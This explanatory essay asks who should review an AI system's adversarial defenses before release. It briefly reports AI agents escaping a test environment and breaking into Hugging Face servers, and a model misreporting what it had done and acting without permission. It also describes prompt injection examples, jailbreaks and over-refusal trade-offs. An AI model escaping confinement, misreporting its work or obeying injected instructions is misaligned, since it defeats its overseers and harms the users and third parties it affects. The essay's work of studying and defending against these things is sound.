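# Who Should Review an AI System's Defenses Against Adversarial Attack Before Deployment

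## Attacks, defenses and what a reviewer has to decide

An adversarial attack is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system misbehave or reveal something, through its inputs, its training data or repeated queries. A defense, or safeguard, is a technical measure for stopping such attacks or limiting what they achieve. Chatbots, face-recognition systems and spam filters can all have defenses, but some defenses make a system less accurate, and others turn away people who meant no harm. So before a system goes into use, someone has to judge whether each defense is worth having and whether it is strong enough. The company that built the system, an independent auditor or a government agency could do this, and the people the system affects may deserve some say in it.

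### The attacks

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date the first known attacks on machine learning to 1988 in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The classic case is the adversarial example, an input that someone has altered so that a model gets it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice, or too trivial to mislead one. Researchers have fooled sign-reading software by putting black and white stickers on road signs that a driver would still have recognized.

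A jailbreak is a technique a user can use to get a model past its safeguards. A trivial example is a pupil talking a school's tutoring chatbot into giving answers it is supposed to withhold. Jailbreaks vary widely in reach. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post by Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes minor jailbreaks, which get at something the safeguards block only out of caution, and narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behavior. A universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of forbidden behavior.

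Prompt injection reaches a model through what it reads. A language model takes in its instructions and its reading matter through the same channel, so text in a web page or an email can act as a command. A hotel might hide a line on its website telling AI assistants to rank it first, and a traveler who asked for a fair comparison would get an advertisement. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish the two by who is working against whom: in a jailbreak the user defies the designer, while in a prompt injection an outsider subverts the user. (The NIST taxonomy has a wider sense of the term, and its name for the hotel's trick is "indirect" prompt injection.)

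Data poisoning happens earlier, while a model is learning. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which appeared on Twitter in 2016, kept learning from the people who talked to it. Some of them fed it abuse, and Microsoft took it down within a day. Around the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to Gmail, trying to mistrain its spam filter.

Membership inference is an attack on privacy in which the attacker works out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If the data come from a study of patients with a rare disease, learning that someone was in the study reveals their diagnosis. In model inversion, the attacker uses a model's outputs to reconstruct an approximation of its training data. Someone with access to a face-recognition system, for example, might recover a rough likeness of the person the system labels with a certain name. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the likeness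 resembles the training photos but does not reproduce them.

### The defenses

Adversarial training adds attacked inputs to the training data with their correct labels, so that the model learns to get them right. It helps, but the model usually becomes less accurate on ordinary inputs, and generating the attacks adds a lot of computation to training. The rough counterpart for chatbots is refusal training, in which developers train the model to decline dangerous requests.

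Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models. One can check the user's requests and another the main model's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains why Anthropic stopped judging answers in isolation: an answer can look innocent until it is read with the question. The replacement judges the two together. Doing that thoroughly for every exchange takes a lot of compute, so a lighter classifier screens everything and passes only the suspicious exchanges to one that uses more compute. On Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, a request that a classifier flags goes to a less capable model, so the user gets a weaker answer instead of none.

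Access limits restrict who can use a system and how much, through caps on queries, identity checks or release to selected customers. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive cybersecurity. Monitoring works after the fact. The operator keeps logs, looks for patterns of misuse, bans accounts and fixes the holes attackers find. Developers usually combine several of these measures, hoping that one will catch what another misses.

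Differential privacy also defends against membership inference. It adds random noise during training and comes with a mathematical bound on how much anyone can learn about a single record. Most defenses have no such guarantee. Cryptographers can prove that certain codes are secure under stated conditions, but according to Vassilev and colleagues, no comparable proofs exist for the machine-learning methods in wide use, and developers adopt many defenses because they seem to work. They also cite a theoretical result that if a model has any probability of showing a behavior, some prompt exists that will bring it out. Anthropic concedes that full resistance to jailbreaks is probably impossible. A reviewer who insists on an unbreakable defense will approve nothing, so the reviewer has to decide how much protection is enough and what is worth giving up for it.

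### Necessity and adequacy

A reviewer has to decide whether a defense is necessary and whether it is adequate. It is necessary if the threat justifies the burdens the defense imposes, and adequate if it is strong enough for the risk it is supposed to reduce. A defense can meet either standard without meeting the other.

Fable 5 had a safeguard that limited its help with developing frontier language models, and at first users could not see when it was active. Open-source researchers objected, and so did AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Anthropic then made the safeguard visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff." A better block rate would not have answered these critics, because they objected to what the company had chosen to do. It is also common for a defense to address a real threat but fail to stop it. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 such defenses,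 most of which had originally shown attack success rates near zero.

It is harder to judge whether a defense is necessary when harmful requests don't look harmful, as is often the case in biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A filter that blocked every question about toxins would also have blocked that work.

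An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful and the rest are benign. Its classifier blocks 99% of the harmful requests and mistakenly blocks 2% of the benign ones. The operator could instead choose a stricter setting, which blocks 99.9% of the harmful requests and 5% of the benign ones.

| Setting (invented figures) | Harmful requests missed | Benign requests wrongly blocked |
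|---|---|---|
| Standard: blocks 99% of harmful, 2% of benign | 1 | 19,998 |
| Strict: blocks 99.9% of harmful, 5% of benign | 0.1 on average | 49,995 |

Harmful requests are so rare that nearly all the requests the classifier blocks are benign. At the standard setting it blocks 99 harmful requests and 19,998 benign ones, so only about one blocked request in 200 is harmful. The strict setting blocks 29,997 more benign requests and, on average, 0.9 more harmful ones, which is 33,330 more wrongful refusals for each additional harmful request stopped.

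Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on what the harmful requests are for. It surely isn't if they are for insulting poems, but a reviewer might accept a far worse ratio if one of them could help somebody build a biological weapon. Testing the classifier more carefully will not settle the question, because tests count the errors of each kind but do not measure how bad a missed request is compared with a wrongful refusal. That comparison is a value judgment, and an awkward one, because wrongful refusals affect users, while the victims of a missed request may never have used the system.

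Anthropic has had to choose such settings in public. It sets its classifiers to flag some requests it knows are probably benign, which it calls a "safety margin," and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5. At launch, the model's classifiers blocked almost all biology queries. Anthropic expected this to frustrate legitimate users but accepted it because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. In August 2026, it began diverting about 85% fewer biology-related requests to a weaker model.

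Part of that change came from a classifier that had become better at telling benign questions from risky ones, and that kind of gain is hardly controversial. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate the general point with a graph of accuracy against robustness. A reviewer can reject some designs on technical grounds alone because an available alternative is plainly better. Among the remaining designs, there is usually "no mathematically best trade-off," and the taxonomy does not include a recommendation about how much risk to tolerate.

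Real classifiers can also refuse far fewer requests than the invented one. Cunningham and colleagues report that their newest system flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier generation, or 500 requests in a million instead of 3,800. So few refusals make it much easier to justify using the classifier at all, but whether it is strong enough is still an open question.

The invented example has so far treated all harmful requests alike, but an average block rate misleads when some are harder to block than others. Suppose that 10 of the 100 harmful requests come from a skilled attacker who has studied the classifier and gets 30% of them through. The other 90 come from people who just type what they want. At the standard setting, the classifier now misses 3 of the attacker's requests and 0.9 of everyone else's, so its average block rate falls from 99% to 96.1%, which still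 looks respectable. But the attacker may need only one good answer, and with ten independent tries at 30% each, the chance of getting at least one is about 97%. If the same trick works just as well at the strict setting, tightening the classifier adds another 29,997 wrongful refusals without reducing the attacker's chance of success.

Cunningham and colleagues encountered a real case of this with an intermediate design. Testers in a bounty program, which pays people for finding flaws, sent it 569,000 queries and found five high-risk vulnerabilities, fewer than one per 100,000 queries. None of their attacks was universal, but experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the same design, using substantial effort and automated tools.

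A claim that defenses are adequate therefore means little unless it specifies the attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advise developers to specify the attacker when they state what their safeguards must achieve. A high block rate may also cover fewer attacks than it seems to. Anthropic reports that a new Fable 5 classifier blocks, in over 99% of cases, the technique that led to the model's suspension in June 2026. The figure applies only to that technique, and the new classifier flags more harmless coding requests than the old one did.

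### Four tasks and the candidates for them

Reviewing a defense can mean examining it, justifying it, certifying it or deciding whether to release the system. Examiners find out how the defense behaves by measuring its errors and by red-teaming, which is testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. In the invented example, they would find the 99% and the 2%, and, if they are good, the 30% as well. Justifying the defense means arguing that the threat warrants 19,998 wrongful refusals and that the remaining risk is tolerable. Certifying it means formally stating, on one's own responsibility, that it meets a standard. Release is a further decision, because releasing a system that meets the standard can still be a bad idea, and whoever is in charge may judge that one that falls short is worth the risk.

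Older fields separate setting a product's requirements from showing that the product meets them, which is called conformity assessment. NIST's slides on the subject distinguish how a product should perform from how anyone knows that it does, who vouches for it, and whether the assurance will still hold next week. The party that vouches may be the supplier. StandardsPortal, a site of the American National Standards Institute, reserves the word "certification" for a third party, independent of buyer and seller. For AI defenses, a broader sense that includes a developer's own signed statement is more useful, since that statement may be the only assurance available.

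In US federal computer security, testing a system is separate from deciding whether to authorize it. NIST (2016) requires an independent assessor to test the security controls of systems in the moderate or high category, but a senior official authorizes the system. Under the federal control that ATO Pathways reproduces, that official must explicitly accept the risk to the organization, to individuals and to the nation. The official is therefore responsible for the decision and cannot blame the tests if the system fails.

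The AI Security Institute has a five-step process for AI safeguards that divides the work differently. The developer states its requirements, describes its planned safeguards, gathers evidence, plans regular reassessment, and then decides whether all this is sufficient. Outsiders mainly help with the evidence, either by collecting it or by checking what the developer collected. The institute would also like them to criticize the final justification, which the developer writes. A company can therefore follow this advice in full and still decide alone whether to release its system, even after outsiders have spent months attacking it.

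The developer, which builds the model, can do all four jobs. So can the deployer, the organization that puts the model to use, at least for its own use. The two may be the same company. When they are not, a hospital that deploys a chatbot, for example, will know more than the developer about how a wrongful refusal affects a nurse's work. An internal safety team, which sits inside the developer but apart from the staff who sell the product, would naturally examine defenses and draft the justification. Independent auditors could examine and certify. Government could take on any of the four jobs, and only government can forbid a release by law.

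The people a system affects, such as patients, job applicants and passers-by in front of a camera, are less obvious candidates for reviewer. They are unlikely to red-team a classifier, but they have a claim to review whether a defense is justified, because a defense can itself do harm. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Albert and colleagues, 2018) shows this with the case of dissidents who wear specially printed glasses to escape a government's face recognition.

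## The case for review inside the company

The developer already does most of this work, and there are good reasons for it to continue. A tester has to know which records were in the training data to find out whether membership inference works against a model, and needs the data itself to search for poisoned records. The developer has both, and its staff also know which safeguards they tried and dropped. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, argues that outside assessment can complement the work of internal teams but not replace it, citing those teams' deep knowledge of their own systems.

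Internal staff can also start early. An outsider who arrives shortly before release reviews a nearly finished system, which is slow and expensive to change. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it goes to customers. During research, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the sealed environment where it trains new models.

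When a defense fails, the people who find the fault can often repair it. Anthropic (2026), on the page where it logs changes to its safety policy, describes plans to respond to new jailbreaks by retraining its classifiers or, if a fix will take too long, by adjusting the model's instructions in the meantime. A company can correct an overcautious defense in the same way. Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology safeguards about two months after launch, a change that would probably have taken longer if a regulator had needed to approve it.

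Secrecy is another reason for internal review. A full account of how a classifier works, including its known weak spots, would be very useful to an attacker, and each additional reader could leak it. The Forum warns that detailed documentation of safeguards could help people exploit them.

The last argument is that the developer is liable if a defense fails. It faces the lawsuits and loses the customers, so it has a reason to get the decision right. This is persuasive for ordinary failures but much less so for the worst ones, because a company can lose at most what it owns, and a biological attack could do far more damage than that. The liability also falls on the company, while the manager who approved the release may have collected a bonus and left.

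Internal review has stopped at least one major release. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the decision fairly routine, since the model would not have been good for users. The company therefore had both safety and commercial reasons to scrap it. A model that customers loved and that attackers could easily use to cause serious harm would be a harder test of internal review.

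### How Anthropic and OpenAI sign off

Both companies publish their procedures, but only for the most serious risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm," meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers catastrophic risks. A jailbreak that gets a tutoring chatbot to do a pupil's homework falls under neither, and the companies handle such cases through other policies.

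Anthropic's procedure centers on a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. The report covers all the company's public models and some that only its staff use. Internal experts assess the risks and write the draft, which describes each model's safeguards and how well they work. Their evidence on jailbreaks comes from red-teaming, bug bounties and intelligence about real attackers. Colleagues then criticize the draft, looking for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic usually also asks some trusted outsiders for comments.

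The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic and choose some of its directors.

The board and the trust normally hear about a decision after the executives have made it. They have to approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk," the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. A full outside review is mandatory only when the report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the report's public version leaves out information that an outside safety researcher would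 need. The trust can also request a review. The reviewers publish their opinion but cannot block a release.

At OpenAI, staff first test what a model can do and write up the results. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, then decides whether the model has reached "High" capability in one of three areas, such as cybersecurity. If it has, staff work out how severe harm could occur, match safeguards to each route, and choose how to measure each safeguard and what level it must reach. They put the results into a Safeguards Report, along with the remaining risk and any notable gaps in the evidence.

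OpenAI's review group can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. The company's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides whether to release and can do so without waiting for the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. OpenAI has outsiders attack the safeguards only if it thinks the release warrants it and can find good testers.

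OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. In its November account of how it manages risk, OpenAI added safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It also wrote that its judgments at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, a looser arrangement than in the 2025 framework.

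Both procedures deal mainly with whether safeguards are adequate. Anthropic has to explain why a model's benefits justify its risks, and OpenAI's advisory group tries to keep its recommendations "targeted and non-disruptive." But neither company lists wrongful refusals among the things its reports must cover. Someone at each company decides, presumably with some care, how many harmless biology questions to block. These documents do not identify who that is or what evidence they need.

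### Independence inside a company

Large companies in other industries have long worried about staff checking their own work, and many use what the Institute of Internal Auditors calls the "three lines" model. The first line is the people who build and run a product and own its risks. The second is the risk staff, who set rules for the first line and challenge its decisions. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board. Under this model, engineers would build a chatbot's classifier, a separate safety team would attack it, and auditors would check whether the attacks took place as described and whether anybody overrode the safety team's objections.

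OpenAI's advisory group resembles a second line, though the executives it advises also choose its members. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is harder to place because the same person oversees resources for the policy, interprets it, receives reports of violations and shares in the final decision. As a partial remedy, a board member must be among those who receive any report about the officer's own conduct. For a third line, Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it applies the policy and, about once a year, an outside check. The outside check covers whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether the results were good.

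A company can also reorganize its second line whenever it likes. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had distributed the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said the research leaders for each risk all report to its head of safety. If so, they still have a separate chain of command, which matters more for their independence than the team's name.

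Banks offer the best working precedent. They use models to price loans and estimate losses, and a bad model can be ruinous. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, another US bank regulator, issued guidance called SR 11-7. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge," which means critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. To give these reviewers the right incentives, the guidance favored separating them from the model's builders and paying them in ways that reward good criticism. Reviewers also need technical skill and enough standing in the bank that the builders can't ignore them.

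Under SR 11-7, validators examined the theory and data behind a model, monitored it in use and compared its predictions with what later happened. Builders could do some of the testing, but somebody with no stake in the outcome had to review their work. An AI company that applied the same standard would have a review team whose bonuses did not depend on the launch date. The team would have the skill to design adaptive attacks and the authority to delay a release until the builders answered its objections. OpenAI's advisory group may well have the skill, but it has formal authority only to make recommendations.

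Effective challenge can fail even where regulators demand it. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on credit derivatives. The bank's own task force later found that a new risk model had understated the danger and depended on staff copying figures by hand between spreadsheets. The bank's model reviewers had approved the model while the trading unit was pressing them to hurry.

Bank validators also have two advantages that reviewers at AI companies mostly lack. Government examiners inspect their work, so a bank that sidelines its validators may have to justify that to its supervisor. Validators can also compare a model's forecasts with real losses, whereas it would be unacceptable to wait for enough biological attacks to learn whether a classifier prevents them. The banking precedent therefore supports internal review only under outside supervision.

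In April 2026 the federal banking agencies replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance that does not cover generative AI. A bank can still apply effective challenge to a chatbot, but it has to work out for itself what that involves.

### What the deployer can check

A hospital or bank that buys a model has its own reasons to review the defenses, and it can learn things that the developer cannot. A hospital can collect real questions from its nurses and count how many the chatbot refuses. It can also hide an instruction in a referral letter and check whether the chatbot reveals another patient's record when it reads the letter. Whether this prompt injection works depends on how the hospital has connected the chatbot to its files, so the developer's tests may not have covered it. The hospital can fix the problem without changing the model, by removing the chatbot's access to records it does not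 need.

Through the interface, the hospital normally can't inspect the training data for poisoning or examine the developer's classifiers, and it doesn't know what attackers have tried on other customers. If the developer updates the model, last month's test results may no longer apply. SR 11-7 addressed a similar problem with models that banks bought from vendors. Even when the vendor kept the code secret, banks still had to validate the model by obtaining the vendor's evidence and test results and by trying the model on their own data.

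Small-scale testing can also miss rare flaws. Suppose the hospital's staff try 300 independent attacks and none succeeds. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts, a common rule of thumb, they can be 95% confident that attacks of that kind succeed less than about 1% of the time. But the serious flaws may be much rarer. At the rate in Anthropic's bounty program, five in 569,000 queries, 300 queries would have less than a 0.3% chance of finding one. A skilled attacker does not choose queries at random, and so may find one sooner than that rate suggests.

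A deployer is well placed to judge wrongful refusals and prompt injection in its own setting, but it has to rely on the developer's claims about universal jailbreaks, or on a reviewer with more resources and better access.

### Outside help on the company's terms

Developers do not generally argue that they should work alone. The Frontier Model Forum describes three uses for outside assessors. They can confirm the company's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning. They can test the system with their own methods, including attacks on its safeguards. They can also supply expertise and extra staff, for example when a test requires specialized biological knowledge. In all three cases the developer decides whether and when to bring them in and how deeply they should look.

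The Forum itself reports that when outsiders repeat a company's tests, they often find subtle but important problems, such as errors in how the company ran the tests. A company that has made such an error doesn't know it needs help, so it is badly placed to decide when an outside check is worthwhile.

In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic goes further and argues that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems, and whether each case is good enough. It also aims for its internal red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties combined. Until it reaches that goal, the company has reason to think that outsiders will find jailbreaks its own staff miss.

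### Scoring the companies' promises

If a company judges its own defenses, outsiders will want to know what it has promised to do. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, first published in December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues from the AI risk organization SaferAI scored the safety frameworks of twelve companies. They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company from 0% to 100% on each one. Firm commitments earned more than phrases like "we may consider." Two researchers did the initial scoring and two others reviewed it. The median company scored 18% overall, and the lowest, Cohere, scored 8%.

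| What was scored | Anthropic | OpenAI | Highest of the twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole framework | 34% | 33% | 34% |
| Risk governance | 49% | 35% | 49% |
| Standard for safeguards, stated in words | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Proof that safeguards against misuse are sufficient | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Outside verification of those safeguards | 10% | 25% | 25% |

The fourth row is the most relevant to adequacy. The highest score was 25%, which six companies received and which Stelling and colleagues use for partial treatment with few details. Companies promised to test their safeguards, or listed ways they might do so, without showing in advance that the planned measures would be enough. No company scored above 10% for setting a measurable target, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. Without a target, a company can wait until it sees its test results to decide what is good enough.

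The study has limitations. The researchers scored documents, so a company with excellent defenses but a terse framework would do badly, and one that ignored its own promises could do well. Their standard was deliberately ambitious, and scoring involves judgment. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. Anthropic's scores are for a policy it replaced in February 2026. The new version has fuller rules for outside review, but Anthropic no longer promises to keep its risks acceptably low regardless of what its competitors do.

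Low scores therefore show how little an outsider can conclude from the frameworks, not that the defenses are weak. Vague promises also weaken the argument from liability. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, but a framework with few firm commitments is hard to violate.

Seven of the twelve companies scored 0% on internal audit. Anthropic's record illustrates some benefits and limits of self-checking. After the first year of its policy, the company reported several lapses on its page of changes. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. The company was candid about these lapses, and outsiders might never have found out otherwise. But Anthropic also judged its own breach, deciding that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then extended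 the interval between evaluations from three months to six. It argued that the longer interval would prevent rushed work, which may be true.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Internal review also depends on reviewers being able to deliver bad news without losing their jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. That July, OpenAI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's main technical contact at OpenAI.

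The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes the researchers' side. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it had fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed he was really fired for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said the company told him he talked too much to outside safety organizations, and he denied leaking its intellectual property. According to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three wrote in an open letter that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

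OpenAI gave a different account. It first said that the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures" (quoted from the Wall Street Journal in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). In a longer statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said that its investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their letter, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It added that it was finalizing contracts with outside safety assessors.

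The public evidence does not show who is right. A company must be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets, and it may have good reasons for not publishing the details. But OpenAI's remaining staff cannot tell from its public statements what the three did wrong. Even if OpenAI's account is entirely true, a cautious employee who works with outside assessors now has a reason to tell them less than the rules allow.

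The written protections offer limited help in a dispute like this. OpenAI lets any employee report a possible violation of its framework and promises to investigate. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports and promises to protect those who make them from retaliation. But when an employee alleges retaliation and the company alleges misconduct, neither framework calls for anyone outside the company to decide between them. The employee can go to court, though a ruling would probably come long after the release.

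## The case for independent auditors and test laboratories

An employee who finds a serious fault in the company's defenses may fear for their job, while an outside auditor risks only losing a client, which matters less if the auditor has many others. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors use confidential information to verify leading AI developers' safety and security claims. Several of its 48 authors work for organizations that might win auditing contracts, including METR and UL Solutions, a product-testing company.

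The central argument for independent auditors and test laboratories is that companies should not assess their own defenses. A developer has to judge whether its system is too risky to sell while competing to sell it first. That competition can lead it to ask its safety team to test fewer things or to sign off before launch day. People who have spent a year building a defense together also tend to have the same ideas about how someone would attack it. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning. The US regulator had let Boeing certify much of its own work, and two of the planes crashed, killing 346 people.

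Auditors who work for several developers can also use what they learn from one when testing another, as far as their contracts allow. If a jailbreak gets past one company's classifier, the auditors can try the same idea on another's.

When a defense's details have to stay secret, a company's published block rate is nearly useless to readers, because they can't check which attacks the testers tried or whether customers get the same settings. An independent auditor can read the details under a confidentiality agreement and publish only the conclusions, as financial auditors do with a company's books. One audit would also serve every customer, including hospitals and banks that can't search for universal jailbreaks themselves.

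The argument for private auditors over a state agency is mostly about speed. Brundage and colleagues believe that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough specialists, and to keep up with new models. Private firms could train academics as part-time auditors, or combine an accounting firm's experience with a small laboratory's skill at red-teaming. Brundage and colleagues also see a danger in giving one institution all the power over AI oversight. They still want governments to set minimum standards for auditors and punish negligent ones.

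This is plausible, but the profession Brundage and colleagues describe hardly existed when they wrote. In late 2025 most outside evaluators had the same access to AI systems as any ordinary user. In finance, which they treat as the richest comparison, auditors approved the accounts of Enron and Wirecard for years while both companies were committing fraud. Brundage and colleagues attribute such failures to auditors' dependence on a few large clients. They also describe an "expectations gap" in finance, where the public believes that an audit rules out fraud but auditors promise much less. A customer could just as easily take "audited" to mean that nobody can jailbreak the model.

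### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make clear what assurance an audit provides. At higher levels, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

| Level | Length | Rough cost | When the authors expected it to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already, in January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
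| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

The authors call their cost estimates very uncertain, and the last two dates assumed that heavy investment would begin soon.

At AAL-1, the auditor can access several versions of a model through an interface like the one customers use, with some extra privileges. The auditor can read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and can switch the safety classifiers on and off. With a biology classifier, for example, the auditor could measure what the model will reveal without the classifier and how much of that the classifier stops. The company also supplies an overview of its safeguards and written statements about how it trained the model.

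An AAL-1 audit can catch basic failures and any dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests. Brundage and colleagues give a sample conclusion: in three weeks, the auditor found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Such an audit could easily miss a jailbreak that takes months to develop, or deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at this level.

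An AAL-2 auditor can examine part of a model's inner workings and remove each safeguard to see what it contributes. The company hands over its unredacted safety cases, along with records of past incidents and release decisions. The auditor interviews staff, reruns a sample of the company's tests, and checks that the audited model is the one customers get. These checks can establish whether the company ran its tests as described and followed its own release procedure, and they can expose cherry-picked results. The auditor still assumes that the unsampled parts resemble the sampled ones and that the company is not actively lying.

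That assumption matters for data poisoning. An AAL-1 auditor sees no training data, and an AAL-2 auditor sees only a sample, which could miss a small number of poisoned records.

At AAL-3, the auditor has access to everything, including all the training data and the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The auditor stays for years, may look into any decision, and follows major releases as they happen. Automated monitoring checks for changes, and the certification lapses after an important one. An auditor at this level could state that the company had carried out no secret training run above an agreed size. The company could still fool the auditor by tampering with the monitoring, so Brundage and colleagues think a very skeptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are highest.

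AAL-4 assumes that the company may be trying to cheat. Several audit teams work independently, make unannounced inspections and take apart samples of hardware to look for tampering. Whistleblowers can earn rewards for revealing hidden computing power. Much of this comes from arms control, and one intended use is checking compliance with an AI safety agreement between the United States and China. Even these auditors could miss a completely new method of evasion.

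Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier AI (general-purpose systems within about a year of the best) and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think the top two levels are not yet achievable, mainly because an auditor can examine everything the company provides and still miss something important. For example, an employee could carry a model's weights out on a USB stick. To rule out a hidden model, the auditor would have to account for how the company used its computing power, and the methods for proving that are immature.

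The evidence that would settle such doubts is often what the company most needs to keep secret. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method, offer a partial solution. A company could use them to prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else, but they still take too much computation for large-scale use. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried a related approach, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use. It uses secure hardware to hide the model from the tester and the tests from the developer.

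The other obstacle is that AI systems keep changing. A company can relax a filter in minutes, which makes an audit of the old setting out of date. When Anthropic relaxed Fable 5's biology safeguards, for example, an auditor who had certified the launch settings would have needed to test the new classifier.

The proposal would have audits cover misuse, unintended behavior, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. It omits wrongful refusals, so it does not address whether a defense's restrictions are necessary. An auditor could follow the proposal closely, confirm that a classifier stops nearly all dangerous biology questions, and never check how many pharmacists it wrongly refuses.

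### Who audits the auditors

Anyone can currently claim to be an AI auditor. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation program with a basic qualification in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, plus endorsements for specialties such as biosecurity or cybersecurity. A firm would earn accreditation through its qualified staff and its quality controls. People without the qualification could do technical work under supervision, which would help the profession grow without letting beginners sign reports.

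The proposal also includes an "auditor of auditors," modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after Enron collapsed. The AI version would be a private nonprofit so that it could pay more than a government agency, but government would have to approve its standards. It could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation. To check an audit, it might have a second auditor repeat the work with the same access. Many board seats would be reserved for people outside both the AI and auditing industries, and several governments could appoint and remove members, so that no single group could take control.

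It is hard to decide what the oversight body should enforce. Auditors following rigid rules would only complete a checklist while attackers changed their methods, but loose rules could let developers shop around for an easy auditor. Brundage and colleagues suggest keeping the goals stable and updating the methods quickly. That is sensible, but two competent auditors could then disagree about whether a classifier is strong enough, and the oversight body would need a way to tell an honest disagreement from a careless audit.

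Accountants and insurers have already begun to offer independent reviews of AI systems. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the American accountants' institute, AICPA, and the AI insurance company AIUC. It combines an established examination of a company's security controls with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits, so she stands to gain if the market grows, but she concedes that experience with internal controls does not qualify someone to judge every part of an AI system.

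### The White House accord

Outside auditing gained an unexpected supporter on September 29, 2026, when President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. His administration had been suspicious of safety evaluators, partly because many have ties to effective altruism, a movement some of whose supporters want to slow AI development. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks had called outside assessments "pseudoscience." Sacks was too harsh, but Brundage and colleagues themselves report that many tests are of doubtful quality and that red-teaming results depend on who does the testing.

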